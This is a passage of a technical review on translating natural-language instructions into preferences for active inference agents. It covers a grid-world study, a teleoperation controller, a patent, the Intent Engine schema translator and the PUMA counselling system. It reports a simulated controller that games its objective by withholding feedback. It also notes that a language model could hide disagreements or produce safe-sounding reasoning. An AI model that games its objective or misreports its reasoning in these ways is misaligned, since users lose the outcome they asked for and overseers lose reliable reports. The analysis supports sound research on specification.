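Torresan and colleagues give a surprising explanation for the dip at around episode 50, and it answers a question left open by an earlier study on the same grid. In that study, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), all the agents were reaching the corner by about episode 38, but fewer than half succeeded in some later episodes. Some policies that never reach the corner had lower risk than policies that do, and the researchers left the reason for later work.

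Risk measures how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. Early on, the agent has little idea where any policy leads, so its predictions are spread over many tiles. As it practises a successful route, its predictions for that route sharpen. It now predicts three steps on tiles other than the corner, each of which counts as a miss under an unshaped goal. For a policy it has rarely tried, the predictions stay spread out and include some chance of being in the corner at every step. These spread-out predictions are closer to a preference sharply peaked on the corner than predictions sharply peaked on other tiles are. The rarely tried policy therefore gets a low risk, even if it leads nowhere near the corner.

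Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose a hard, unshaped goal gives each wrong tile a probability of 0.001 and the corner the remaining 0.992. Each step on which the agent is certain of being on a wrong tile then adds −ln 0.001, or 6.9, to the risk, and each step on which it is certain of being in the corner adds almost nothing. A policy that the agent knows will succeed spends three steps on wrong tiles and one in the corner, for a total risk of 20.7. A policy that it knows will fail, by moving back and forth between the first two tiles, spends all four steps on wrong tiles, for a total risk of 27.6.

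If the agent knows nothing about a policy, it gives every tile a probability of one ninth at every step. The expected surprisal is then eight ninths of 6.9, or 6.1. Risk is this surprisal minus the entropy of the prediction, which is ln 9, or 2.2. The risk is therefore 3.9 per step and 15.8 in total, which is a better score than that of the policy that works.

| Preference | Known to succeed | Known to fail | Never tried |
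|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 0.001 on each wrong tile | 20.7 | 27.6 | 15.8 |
| Extremely hard: 10^−16 on each wrong tile | 110.5 | 147.4 | 122.2 |
| Soft: probability divided by e for each move away from the corner | 9.3 | 17.3 | 2.5 |

The general result behind these numbers comes from *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021), which shows that an agent minimising its divergence from a preferred distribution both maximises expected log-preference and keeps its predicted future as broad as possible. On the grid, the credit for breadth is at most 2.2 per step, whatever the preferences, while the penalty for a wrong tile has no upper limit. Millidge and colleagues note that the drive for breadth disappears in the limit of a highly peaked preference, and with the extremely hard goal in the table the successful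 route does score best. The switch to that route comes when each wrong tile has a probability of about one in seven million.

Torresan and colleagues propose soft goals as a way to limit the problem. The bottom row of the table suggests the opposite, because softening a goal shrinks the penalties but doesn't change the credit for breadth. A soft goal might still help because it rewards getting closer, and because an agent that has learned its individual moves will seldom be as ignorant as the one in the calculation. The measured difference between soft and hard goals is too small to show whether soft goals help.

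Combining soft goals with shaping also caused a problem. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so no policy can produce the spread of positions that a soft preference describes. Every policy's risk settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between the policies that succeed and those that fail. Hard, shaped goals avoid both difficulties because a route that meets its target at every step has a risk close to zero, and a vague prediction cannot have a lower one.

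Two other parts of the agent kept most episodes on course. Its perceptual stage lowered the probability of policies with uncertain consequences, though not always by enough. The agent also chose each action by its total probability across policies, and all six successful policies begin with a move right or down. When the totals were close, a wrong move sometimes won, which caused the drops in success. An agent that followed its most probable policy would have gone wrong more often with the same preferences. It would also have learned from the mistake, because trying a policy removes the uncertainty that made that policy attractive. Such mistakes are harmless on an empty grid, but in a room with a vase the agent might break it.

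### What the sentence leaves open

"Go to the bottom-right corner" fits all four distributions, but depending on which one they were given, agents either succeeded every time after a handful of episodes or succeeded only about three times in four.

A translator can't simply adopt the version that worked best. To write a hard, shaped goal for the grid, it needs the map and the number of moves available, and it has to pick one of six routes, so it does most of the agent's planning itself. If its map is out of date, the error goes into the preferences, and the agent can't distinguish a waypoint the person asked for from one the translator guessed.

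The unshaped versions need less knowledge but still add something that isn't in the sentence. A single preference that applies at every step makes the agent prefer to be in the corner as soon as possible. A soft goal makes stopping one tile short nearly as good as arriving, which would suit someone who wants a robot out of the way but not someone who wants it on its charging dock. Torresan and colleagues observe that reward designers face much the same choices.

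A translator could get some of this information by asking. The answer to "Does it matter which way it goes?" determines whether to write waypoints, and the answer to "Is close good enough?" determines whether the goal should be soft or hard. Neither answer would show whether a hard goal would make an untried policy look attractive, because that depends on what the agent has learned so far. To find out, a translator would need access to the agent's predictions, or a designer would need to test the preferences at several stages of learning.

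### A controller that withheld feedback

Every version of the goal in the grid specified the correct corner, but Falcone's simulation includes a controller with preferences over the wrong observation.

People who operate a robot arm remotely can come to experience it as part of their own body, which researchers call the sense of embodiment. One possible design goal is to make the device's feedback match what the operator predicts. However, the controller cannot observe those predictions, and a device that returns no feedback trivially satisfies an objective that only penalises mismatch.

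Falcone's controller is an active inference agent whose environment is the operator. It tries to infer the operator's level of embodiment, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how much they rely on vision or on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Every second it observes pupil size, three measures of gaze, and whether the task is going well. Every five seconds it can change the setting, which combines one of three feedback strengths with one of three mappings, suited to people who rely on vision, on proprioception or on both. It plans one step ahead.

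The study ran 300 synthetic operators through 120-second sessions under each of eleven conditions. The full controller had a log-preference score of +2 for task success and −2 for an error, with scores from +1 to −1 for gaze patterns that accompany high or low embodiment. A separate rule, the floor, barred it from the weakest feedback. The naive controller made the same inferences about the operator but preferred only small pupil responses, as a stand-in for small prediction errors. It had no preference about the task and no floor.

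| Controller | Embodiment, last 60 seconds | Task success | Time at weakest feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed setting | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Naive preference, no floor | 1.35 | 0.74 | 19% |
| Naive preference, with floor | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Full preferences, no floor | 1.68 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Information gain only, no floor | 0.78 | 0.72 | 26% |

The naive controller found the trivial solution of withholding feedback, mostly with operators who leaned mildly towards one sense. It did so because none of the three mappings suited them exactly, so some conflict between the senses always remained. With those operators it spent over a third of the session at the weakest feedback, and task success fell to about 0.60. Falcone describes this collapse as "expected by construction", since the simulation assumes that pupils respond to conflict and that stronger feedback causes more conflict.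 The result illustrates a failure that theory already predicted, but it provides little evidence of how often real operators would encounter it.

With the full preferences, the controller never used the weakest feedback, even when the floor was removed. A preference for task success alone also prevented the collapse, as did a preference for the signs of embodiment alone. Adding the floor to the naive controller ruled out the worst setting, but the controller then spent about half of the last minute at the middle strength, and task success stayed at 0.81.

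The preferences that solved the problem in this study and the naive objective that failed were both explicit preference vectors in the same format. The naive objective failed because of what it left out. A translator could easily write a similar objective for the instruction "Make the arm feel natural", since small pupil responses are a plausible sign of a comfortable operator. They stop being a reliable sign once a controller chooses its actions to produce them.

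The exact size of the preferences mattered little here. When Falcone halved the full controller's preferences or increased them by 50%, its advantage over the fixed setting stayed between 0.88 and 0.89. In the household example, a change from 0.9 to 0.6 reversed the robot's choice because quietness and tidiness called for different plans. For most of Falcone's operators, the same device setting served both the task and embodiment. The synthetic operators also follow much the same equations that the controller assumes. When Falcone let reliance on vision or proprioception vary continuously, instead of limiting it to the controller's five types, the advantage dropped from 0.96 to 0.52.

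A separate test with 200 operators measured the effect of omitting a preference. When embodiment improved task success, a controller with a preference only for task success still chose settings that raised embodiment by 0.83 over the fixed setting. When Falcone removed that link, the task-only controller raised embodiment by just 0.14, while controllers with a preference for the signs of embodiment still raised it by 0.83. An instruction such as "Help her finish the job" would have been adequate with the link but badly underspecified without it, and a translator given only that sentence could not tell which case applied.

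Information gain did not make up for the omission. In the main experiment, controllers with and without information gain achieved the same embodiment and task success for all 300 operators. When neither task success nor the gaze signals carried information about embodiment, the controller with information gain spent 30 per cent of the last minute away from the best fixed setting and ended 0.24 below it, while the one without it stayed where it was and lost nothing.

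## Translation through a fixed schema: a patent and a cloud-computing system

In both simulation studies, a researcher who knew the agent's model wrote the preferences. A language model doing the same job might write a preference for something the agent can't observe, or give a number in the wrong format. A schema limits what it can write by declaring a set of fields and the permitted values for each. The language model fills in the fields, and an ordinary program checks them before the agent uses them. For the household robot, the schema might have one field for the state of the room and one for noise, each holding two positive probabilities that sum to one. If the language model added a field for "atmosphere" or gave quiet a probability of 1.4, the program would reject the output.

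Verses AI, a Vancouver company that builds software based on active inference, holds a patent on an agent that people specify in natural language through a fixed schema. Measurements of how well such translation works come from other sources, mainly a cloud-computing system called Intent Engine. Intent Engine does not use active inference, but it produces the kind of target that active inference agents have already used as preferences.

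### What the patent claims

Verses AI filed a provisional application for *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025) in July 2023 and the full application a year later. The US patent office granted it as patent 12,393,581 in August 2025. The 13 inventors include Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated active inference. The first of the patent's ten claims describes a series of steps that starts with a sentence and ends with a device.

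A large language model, or equivalent software, turns each of a user's natural-language descriptions into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors go into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them, where the user can add, read, change and delete entries in natural language. A modelling language called HSML fixes the format. Each entity has a type, a schema with a field for the vector, a "vector space" describing the vector's layout, links to other entities, and "datalinks", which the claim does not define. Active inference software then scores the agent's policies by their expected free energy, which it computes from a model whose parameters correspond to the stored vectors. According to *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, HSML comes from the IEEE P2874 standards project and can also represent activities and rules about who may do what.

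If someone told the household robot, "There's a vase on the shelf," this system would create an entity for the vase and link it to the shelf. The Pac-Man example lacked this kind of variable for its ghosts. But claim 1 doesn't mention preferences, which a working version would need to calculate expected free energy. The claim doesn't specify whether they come from the user's sentences or from a designer, or which of the model's arrays the vectors fill. It also doesn't include a separate step for checking the language model's output.

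A patent claim defines what the owner can stop others from making or selling, and claim 1 reports no test. In Verses AI's *VERSES® Receives Patent for Specifying Domain Models with Active Inference Agents* (2025), the company's chief technology officer says the invention lets businesses express "domain models" in natural language, also without giving results. The claim shows that the company has a design for turning sentences into an active inference model, but it provides no evidence of how often a language model would fill the graph correctly.

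### How Intent Engine fills in its form

Large online services often consist of many small programs, which can run on machines near their users (the "edge") or in distant data centres (the "cloud"). Operators specify what each program needs through service-level objectives, measurable targets such as a maximum delay or a limit on processor use. Writing these objectives takes expertise. *Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) describes a translator that writes them from a request in ordinary language. Other software then determines where the program should run.

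The form allows nine kinds of constraint, covering location; the capacity and current use of processor, memory and storage; and two properties of the network connection. It has no field for cost, energy, privacy or delay, even though delay is a standard service-level objective. A developer can add fields, but without one for delay, an operator who wants a fast response has to ask for something else, such as high bandwidth.

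The language model first extracts the constraints from the request. It is prompted not to invent numbers and to record a location only if the operator named one. A program then checks each constraint and rejects the request if a quantity is not on the list or a unit makes no sense. It also rejects the request if the lowest permitted value of a quantity is above the highest, as when an operator asks for processor use of at least 70 per cent and at most 50 per cent, or if the operator asks for both the highest and the lowest value of the same quantity. If the request names both "edge" and "cloud" as locations, the program changes them to "both" instead of rejecting the request.

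Some constraints depend on the current state of the machines. "Pick the node with the lowest current memory utilization" contains no number, so Intent Engine looks one up. It records the state of every machine every ten minutes, retrieves the relevant parts of the record and has the language model fill in the value. In one example, the phrase became "memory utilization at most 34.271 per cent". The program then checks the completed form again.

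### How often the form was right

Islam and Calheiros tested the system on 716 requests, of which 521 were valid and 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or outside the schema. They based 216 on a small network of four Raspberry Pi computers and two rented cloud machines, and had a language model write the other 500 as variations. They compared the system with language models that received the same requests and the full record of the machines' state. These models were given either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions and six worked examples (few-shot), with or without a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared it with a parser they wrote that used fixed rules and no language model.

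They measured correctness with the F1 score, which combines the share of a translator's constraints that are right with the share of the right constraints that it found. A constraint had to match exactly, including its number and unit. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 mini as the language model. The last three columns give the percentage of responses to all 716 requests that had each kind of error.

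| Method | F1, valid requests | Unsupported constraint | Wrong or missing value | Broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.331 | 30.5% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Few-shot | 0.751 | 15.4% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| Few-shot, step by step | 0.758 | 13.4% | 26.1% | 0.6% |
| Intent Engine | 0.941 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |

The rule-based parser scored 0.666. Intent Engine also outscored every prompting method with two other language models, though by smaller margins. It scored 0.870 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.794 for the best prompting method, and 0.903 with DeepSeek V4-Flash, against 0.779.

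With few-shot prompting, the language model learned the format from worked examples and broke it in only one response in 700, slightly less often than Intent Engine. But a quarter of its responses contained a wrong or missing value, and a developer who checked only the format would have missed almost all of these errors.

Ericsson engineers Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) found an even larger gap in a translator for mobile networks. In *From Intents to Actions*, they had a small language model turn an operator's goals into a structured template for an optimiser. Before they trained the model on this task, all its templates fitted the schema, but only 11.3 per cent were entirely correct. It identified the right objectives 45 per cent of the time and the right constraints 21.5 per cent of the time. After training, 98 per cent of the templates were correct, but the share that fitted the schema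 was still 100 per cent, so it did not reflect the improvement.

Intent Engine did worst on constraints whose values it had to look up, with an F1 score between 0.62 and 0.71, depending on the complexity of the request. Without retrieval it scored zero on these constraints because it had no access to the machines' state. An active inference agent might avoid part of this problem, because a preference vector that slopes downwards expresses "the lower the better" without a number from the current record. The translator would still have to choose how steep the slope should be.

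Intent Engine rejected all but three of the 195 invalid requests, or 98.5 per cent. It did worst on contradictory requests, rejecting 93.9 per cent, even though its program checks for contradictions directly. The program checks only what the language model has extracted, so if the model drops half of a contradiction, the other half looks like a reasonable request. The same could happen when an operator asks for edge placement and a low carbon footprint, since the model is instructed to leave out anything the schema doesn't support.

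The researchers also fed the translations to a simple placement program, which picks the first machine that satisfies every constraint. They used the 399 valid requests for which a suitable machine existed. Placement failed 30.8 per cent of the time with the best prompting method and 2.1 per cent with Intent Engine. Almost all of the improvement came from cases in which the program found no matching machine, which fell from 29.3 to 0.8 per cent. Cases in which it chose an unsuitable machine barely changed, falling from 1.5 to 1.3 per cent, or from about six requests to five.

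An operator notices when the placement program finds no machine, but may not notice when it picks the wrong one. An active inference agent with finite preferences ranks its policies and chooses one even if none meets the objective, so it has no equivalent of "no match". Some mistranslations that stopped the placement program would therefore make such an agent act on the wrong goal.

### From an objective to a preference vector

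*Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference* (Casamayor Pujol, Sedlak and colleagues, 2025) expresses service-level objectives as preferred observations for active inference agents. Three agents run a simulated video service. The Producer controls a street camera, the Worker blurs faces on a nearby server, and the Consumer manages the viewer's phone or vehicle. Each objective is an observation modality, and the researchers wrote its preferences by hand as log-probabilities for pymdp.

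The Worker's latency objective has two outcomes, missing the deadline for a batch of images and meeting it. The preference vector assigns 0.1 to missing it and 3 to meeting it. A softmax converts these values to preferred probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so the natural log of the preferred probability is 2.9 lower for a missed deadline than for a met one.

The same method can turn one of Intent Engine's records into a preference vector. Its dataset includes a request to keep processor use below 65 per cent, which becomes a record with a quantity, a comparison, a number and a unit. Suppose the agent sorts processor use into four levels: below 50 per cent, 50 to 65, 65 to 80, and above 80. The first two satisfy the objective. With the same difference of 2.9 between success and failure, the vector assigns a probability of 0.474 to each of the first two levels and 0.026 to each of the others.

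The record determined which levels are acceptable, and people chose everything else, including the boundaries between levels. If the levels had been 0 to 60, 60 to 80 and 80 to 100, no vector could have separated 64 per cent from 66. The difference of 2.9 came from another paper, where it applied to a different objective. Treating the two acceptable levels equally was also a choice, and Casamayor Pujol and colleagues did not do so for energy. Their Consumer meets its energy objective at low or medium consumption, but its vector of 3, 2.5 and 0.5 for low, medium and high makes it prefer low to medium. That suits an operator who wants to save energy wherever possible, but not one who only wants to stay under a limit.

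Converting a target into a distribution can also change its meaning. These agents observe their own states perfectly, so, as with the household robot, the score is risk alone. If the preferred probability of meeting the deadline is 0.95, a plan that the agent predicts will never be late has a risk of 0.054. A plan that it predicts will be late one time in ten scores better, with a risk of 0.018, because its predictions are closer to the preferred distribution. That ranking would surprise an operator who asked for at least 95 per cent of batches on time. Raising the preferred probability to 0.999 changes the risks to 0.001 and 0.37 respectively, which reverses the ranking, so a translator should not simply copy the percentage from the objective into the vector.

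### Objectives that compete

Intent Engine's constraints have no field for importance. Its placement program doesn't need one, because a machine either satisfies every constraint or is unsuitable. An active inference agent trades objectives off against each other, and the numbers in its preference vectors determine how much of one it will give up for another.

In the video service, the Producer prefers not to receive requests from the other two agents to change the camera settings. The penalty is 1.25 for a request from the Worker and 2.5 for one from the Consumer, because the researchers wanted to prioritize satisfaction at the end of the pipeline. The Worker had the most difficulty meeting its objectives. Casamayor Pujol and colleagues attribute this mainly to a conflict between its latency and energy objectives, but they suggest that the Producer's priorities may also have made the Worker's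 results more variable.

The Consumer's vectors contain a more worrying trade. One of its objectives is that the privacy filter works correctly on each frame, and the vector for this assigns 0.25 to failure and 3 to success, a difference of 2.75. The difference between medium and high energy consumption is 2. If we leave out information gain and the other objectives, the agent would accept an increase of up to 73 percentage points in the chance of a privacy failure to avoid going from medium to high consumption. This choice could arise because the Consumer has to switch on a communication channel, which uses energy, to request different camera settings. In the experiments with hand-written transition models, the Consumer met its objectives almost all the time, so it can rarely have made this trade. But few people who wrote "protect privacy and save energy" would have agreed to it.

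Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, argue that a service-level objective is a condition the system must maintain, and that treating it as one term of a reward, to be traded against others, is a "category error". They suggest hard constraints or preferred outcome distributions instead, but note that nobody has shown that active inference solves the problem of managing such services. Dustdar also worked on the video service. The objection is a good one for privacy, but using a preferred distribution does not answer it when the agent adds the log-preferences of separate modalities. The Consumer still trades privacy against energy, which is the same kind of exchange they object to in a reward. Banning policies that are too likely to break an objective would prevent this trade, though someone would have to define "too likely".

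The video agents showed that preferences based on service-level objectives can produce useful behaviour. They met over 90 per cent of their objectives when researchers supplied the transition models, and about 80 per cent when they had to learn the models during runs of 200 steps. Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for each objective they met did worse after 400,000 training steps, but met their objectives consistently after 40 million. The active inference agents needed much less experience, but experts had chosen their preferences and the structure of their models, so the experiment did not test translation.

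### What a checker can catch

A program that sees only the completed form can detect some errors and not others.

| Error | Example | Can the program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported quantity | "The lowest carbon footprint" | Yes |
| No usable value | "Reasonable" memory use | Yes |
| Contradiction | Highest and lowest memory use together | Yes, if both reach the form |
| Wrong number of entries | Four preferences for three energy levels | Yes |
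| Reversed comparison | Processor use at least 65 per cent instead of at most | No |
| Missing constraint | "At the edge" left out | No |
| Wrong strength | Energy that outweighs privacy | No |

The example with four preferences comes from Casamayor Pujol and colleagues, who give the Worker's energy preferences as "3, 2.5, 0, 5", although energy consumption has only three levels. The Consumer's otherwise identical vector suggests that the last two entries should be a single 0.5, whose decimal point became a comma. A program that counted the entries would catch this error. But if the translator responded by deleting the zero, the resulting vector of 3, 2.5 and 5 would pass the same check. After a softmax, it would give high consumption a preferred probability of 0.82, and the agent would try to use more energy than intended.

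A designer could catch more errors by requiring that energy preferences never rise with consumption, which would reject that vector, or that privacy outweigh energy by some minimum factor. For the household robot, the form could label its numbers as probabilities or log-probabilities, so that the program could convert them instead of misreading 0.9 and 0.1. But each of these rules depends on somebody judging what users want before the instruction arrives. A rule against preferring loud to quiet would be right for almost every household request, but wrong for "Make some noise so the burglars think we're in."

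Range limits have a similar weakness. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for "quiet" are both valid, but they led the household robot to opposite choices. A limit that excluded 0.6 would exclude it even when the person only mildly preferred quiet.

An objective can also go out of date without any change to the form. Casamayor Pujol and colleagues moved the Worker to a different machine after 75 steps. The new machine used much more energy, so the old consumption target became extremely hard to meet. They conclude that the target needed redefining. Intent Engine's looked-up values go out of date sooner. "At most 34.271 per cent" was a reasonable translation of "lowest" when the monitor recorded it, but ten minutes later every machine might be busier than that. A checker could compare the form with the latest record, but it would also need the original word "lowest" to replace the old number correctly.

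Islam and Calheiros recommend that someone inspect the objectives before a critical system acts on them. A schema makes this easier, because an operator can check in a few seconds whether "processor use at most 65 per cent" matches what they asked for. It is much harder to judge whether 0.474 and 0.026 are the right preferences. A system that translates objectives into preferences could show the operator the objective and what the numbers would lead the agent to do, such as risking a privacy failure to save energy.

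## Preferences left as sentences: a proposal and a counselling system

People can check a sentence more easily than a vector, so one option is to leave out the probabilities and let the agent plan with the sentence itself. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes this as a way to build advanced AI that people can inspect and correct. PUMA, a counselling system from May 2026, works similarly, although its equations include a preference distribution.

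### A generative model in English

Wen takes his examples from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wen turns each of the four arrays into a kind of sentence.

| Array | What replaces it | Wen's example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hypotheses about what each state looks like | A pattern with diagonal symmetry has matching elements on both sides of the diagonal |
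| B | Accounts of what actions do | Rotating turns the pattern 90 degrees clockwise and keeps its structure |
| C | Value statements | "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases" |
| D | Starting assumptions | Most puzzles involve geometric changes that keep the core pattern |

To plan, the agent drafts several policies, and a language model ranks them by discussing which would teach the agent more and which would better fit the value statements. Wen gives the standard formula for expected free energy, including P(o|C), but the ranking comes from what he calls "iterative natural language reasoning", and no step assigns probabilities to outcomes. In *The Missing Reward* (2025), which argues against hand-engineered rewards, he likewise puts "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" directly in the "C matrix" without a number.

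Other researchers have built agents that keep their beliefs in words. In *ABBEL* (2025), a language model plays games such as Wordle by writing down what it believes, choosing a move from those notes and the instructions, and then revising the notes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that records the forecast event's probability as a number alongside its written beliefs. The paper states that the agent's updates only resemble Bayesian inference, because it has no explicit likelihood and computes no formal posterior. Wen's agent would lack both as well. It would follow the outline of active inference, but whether its choices minimised expected free energy would depend on how the language model reasoned.

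### The case against matrices

Wen objects that numeric arrays are opaque in complex environments, and that the preferences in them are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. He also argues that the arrays take deep expertise to build and scale poorly to real tasks.

He has a good case on effort and scale. The household robot needed a joint table of probabilities to follow an instruction of a few words about keeping quiet during a nap. A sentence can also preserve meaning that a table loses. Intent Engine's number for "lowest" could soon go out of date, but an agent that kept the word could apply it to the state of the machines when it acted. A capable language model would also probably infer that waking the baby defeats the purpose of being quiet, which the translator's first table failed to express.

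But writing in English may not remove the need for experts. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents made better decisions when they were given accurate beliefs about their current situation, but for each benchmark the researchers had to hand-craft the system that supplied those beliefs.

Wen is only partly right that preference vectors are opaque. Anyone who knows which entry stands for which outcome can read a vector that gives 0.9 to quiet and 0.1 to loud. It is harder to see which plan those numbers favour, and a sentence makes that no easier. With numbers, one can at least do a calculation, like the one which showed that the Consumer in the video service was giving up privacy to save energy. An agent instructed to "protect privacy and save energy" might do the same, and nobody could discover this by reading the instruction.

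### A readable sentence is not a distribution

Wen's own value statement shows how much a sentence can leave open. Setting information gain aside, suppose the agent has found two rules that might solve a puzzle. It expects the short rule to pass all the tests with probability 0.7 and the long, complicated one to pass them with probability 0.95.

One possible reading of "95%" is as the strength of the preference for simplicity, which gives 0.95 to a simple solution and 0.05 to a complicated one. The gap in log-preference is then ln 19, or 2.94, in favour of the short rule. The long rule is 25 percentage points more likely to pass, so the agent will choose it only if the log-preference gap between passing and failing is more than 2.94 / 0.25, or 11.8, which requires a preferred probability of failure below about one in 130,000. The agent therefore submits the short rule if the language model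 translates "all test cases" into a preferred failure probability of one in a thousand, but the long rule if the figure is one in a million.

But "with 95% confidence" could also mean that the agent must be 95% sure of a solution before submitting it. This reading rules out the short rule, however much the agent values simplicity.

In Wen's framework, the language model has to settle such questions whenever it compares policies, so leaving C as a sentence makes the translation part of every comparison, where it is harder to check. A translator that writes a vector sets the strength of each preference once and leaves a record, whereas a language model that reasons from the sentence could give simplicity more weight in one comparison than in the next. It might also prefer a first plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Even a badly chosen numerical vector cannot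 produce such a cycle, because every policy gets a single score.

How often this would happen depends on how consistent the language model is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that a model's outputs generally become easier to predict from an inferred belief as capability rises. Better models may therefore make Wen's approach more workable. Still, an agent could hold steady beliefs about whether a rule will pass while varying in how much it cares about simplicity.

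Comparing the preferences an agent states with those its choices imply could test this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides some of the tools. The study placed a language-model agent in a grid world with known best actions, inferred its preferences from its behaviour, and checked whether its actions fitted the information it had. It also found that altering the agent's written reasoning could strongly redirect it. That supports Wen's view that people could steer an agent through text, but it also means an unintended change to the text might have a large effect.

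### Checking one formula against another

Wen proposes a safeguard that relies on the main quantities in active inference having more than one equivalent formula. For planning, the language model ranks the policies twice, once by information gain and pragmatic value and once by risk and ambiguity. The two rankings should match. If they don't, the model keeps reasoning until they do. Wen applies the same method to variational free energy, which measures how well the agent's current beliefs account for what it has observed.

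Comparing the two rankings could catch some careless reasoning. For instance, they might differ if the model failed to account for one plan leaving it in the dark. But the formulas are equal only when they use the same predictions and preferences, so any mistake in the preferences would affect both rankings.

In the household robot example, if the translator mistakenly sets quiet at 0.6, which is too weak for "quietly", both formulas score hand tidying at 0.38 and vacuuming at 0.57. Comparing the scores would therefore not reveal the mistake.

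Requiring the model to continue until it reaches agreement also weakens the test. A language model can make two explanations agree by rewording one of them, and the final text may not show whether it corrected an error or only hid the disagreement. Recording how often the first attempts disagreed would be more informative. Wen raises a similar concern about Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. He warns that models may learn to produce "safe-sounding" responses that have little to do with their behaviour. He thinks active inference offers stronger guarantees because of its mathematics, but his agent discusses the quantities in the equations without computing them, so those guarantees don't apply to it.

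### Preferences passed down through layers

Wen's full system contains many agents in a hierarchy, with human values at the outermost layer. A person's preferences go to the top agent, which turns them into instructions for the agents below, and so on until one of them can act. Error reports travel back up. An agent can do a job itself, assign it to an agent with a good record, or advertise it and recruit a new agent.

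Each agent has a Markov blanket, the boundary through which it affects and receives information from everything outside. Wen argues that these boundaries contain failures, because a lower agent's error cannot spread without approval from above. He also argues that preferences stay consistent with human values as they move down, but he doesn't explain how the system would ensure this. At each handover, an agent interprets one sentence and writes another, so a request can change a little at each layer. If each handover preserved the meaning 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a request would keep its meaning through four handovers 81 per cent of the time.

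The command must also convey how strong a preference is. In Wen's system, an agent that is more confident in its predictions and preferences gives a more assertive command, and a less confident one leaves more room for new evidence. Wen calls this confidence precision, which is not the usual meaning of the term. The agent below must work out from the wording how firmly to follow the command. "Keep the noise down" and "You must keep the noise down" differ in force, but people would disagree about how much extra mess the second one justifies.

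Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's request. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and starting beliefs to escape the impasse. Wen proposes putting unchangeable safety constraints in the prompts and requiring any intermediate goals to be written as extensions of the core preferences. That might protect the constraints someone remembered to include, but a word in the request such as "quietly" probably wouldn't be among them, and the system might drop it to make progress.

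### What the planned tests would show

Wen acknowledges that the work "remains conceptual" and that the predicted behaviour is hypothetical. He also warns that reasoning in natural language could become too complex to compute or debug. He planned to test the framework on ARC, and also to measure how agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, and how human-like their reasoning looks. He does not appear to have published any results.

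ARC would test some parts of the framework much better than others. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again swapping Python for English*, describes a solver that writes its rules in English, though it does not use active inference. A language model proposes instructions for a puzzle, then revises them based on where the resulting grid differs from the correct one. ARC Prize (2025), the competition's organiser, treats such "refinement loops" as a main theme of that year's results. English can evidently work as a language for describing what actions do, the part of the model Wen labels B.

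An ARC puzzle barely requires translating preferences, because the goal is always to produce the correct grid and the examples show what counts as correct. It has no trade-off like the one in "tidy the room quietly", where the solver must decide how much tidiness to sacrifice for quiet. The measure of preference drift comes closer to testing this translation, but an agent that misread a constraint in the same way throughout would score as perfectly stable. Human-like reasoning would also not show that the agent had followed the reasons it gave.

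### PUMA's model of a client

PUMA, short for Prospective User-state Modeling for Action selection, does have results. It conducts motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. Its hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages. In precontemplation, the client doesn't recognise a problem. In contemplation, they recognise one but have no concrete next step. In preparation, they talk about taking a step.

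After each client message, a language model estimates the current stage and revises two sets of written rules, one about how this client talks in each stage and one about how the client responds to different actions. It then chooses one of 17 counselling actions, such as asking an open question or offering a new way to see the problem, and writes a reply.

PUMA's developers choose the action with the lowest score on a modified form of expected free energy:

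G(a) = E[ H[ Q(s|o,a) ] ] − E[ ln P_pref(o) ]

Here a is the counselling action, s is the client's next stage and o is the client's next message. The first term is the expected uncertainty about the client's stage after PUMA reads the message. The second favours actions likely to lead to preferred messages.

The developers drop the other half of information gain, the uncertainty before the message, because they assume it varies negligibly between actions. That is surprising for a system that models how different actions move clients to different stages. Suppose one action would leave the client in contemplation with probability 0.95 and in preparation with probability 0.05, and the client's reply would reveal nothing about which. A second action would make both stages equally likely, and the reply would identify the right one 80 per cent of the time. The first action has an information gain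 of zero and the second 0.19 nats. But the uncertainty remaining after the reply is 0.20 nats for the first and 0.50 for the second, so PUMA's formula favours the first.

### Who decides what PUMA prefers

P_pref looks like the kind of distribution a translator would need to write. The published appendix describes it as a distribution that encodes desired outcomes, but neither the settings nor the prompts give it any values. The settings include a weight of 0.4 for information and 0.6 for preferences, which in the formula would give the same ranking as equal weights with every log-preference multiplied by 1.5.

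The prompt for selecting an action contains the client's estimated stage, excerpts from both sets of rules and the list of actions, but no probabilities and neither of those weights. It instructs the language model to consider what it still needs to learn and "What action would best advance the patient toward change?" The model returns only the name of an action. The preference used in the decision is therefore a phrase written by the developers, which the language model interprets for each client.

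PUMA uses numbers for its beliefs but provides no comparable numbers for inspecting its preferences. To update its beliefs, it combines the stage probabilities suggested by the latest message, weighted 0.65, with those it forecast on the previous turn, weighted 0.35.

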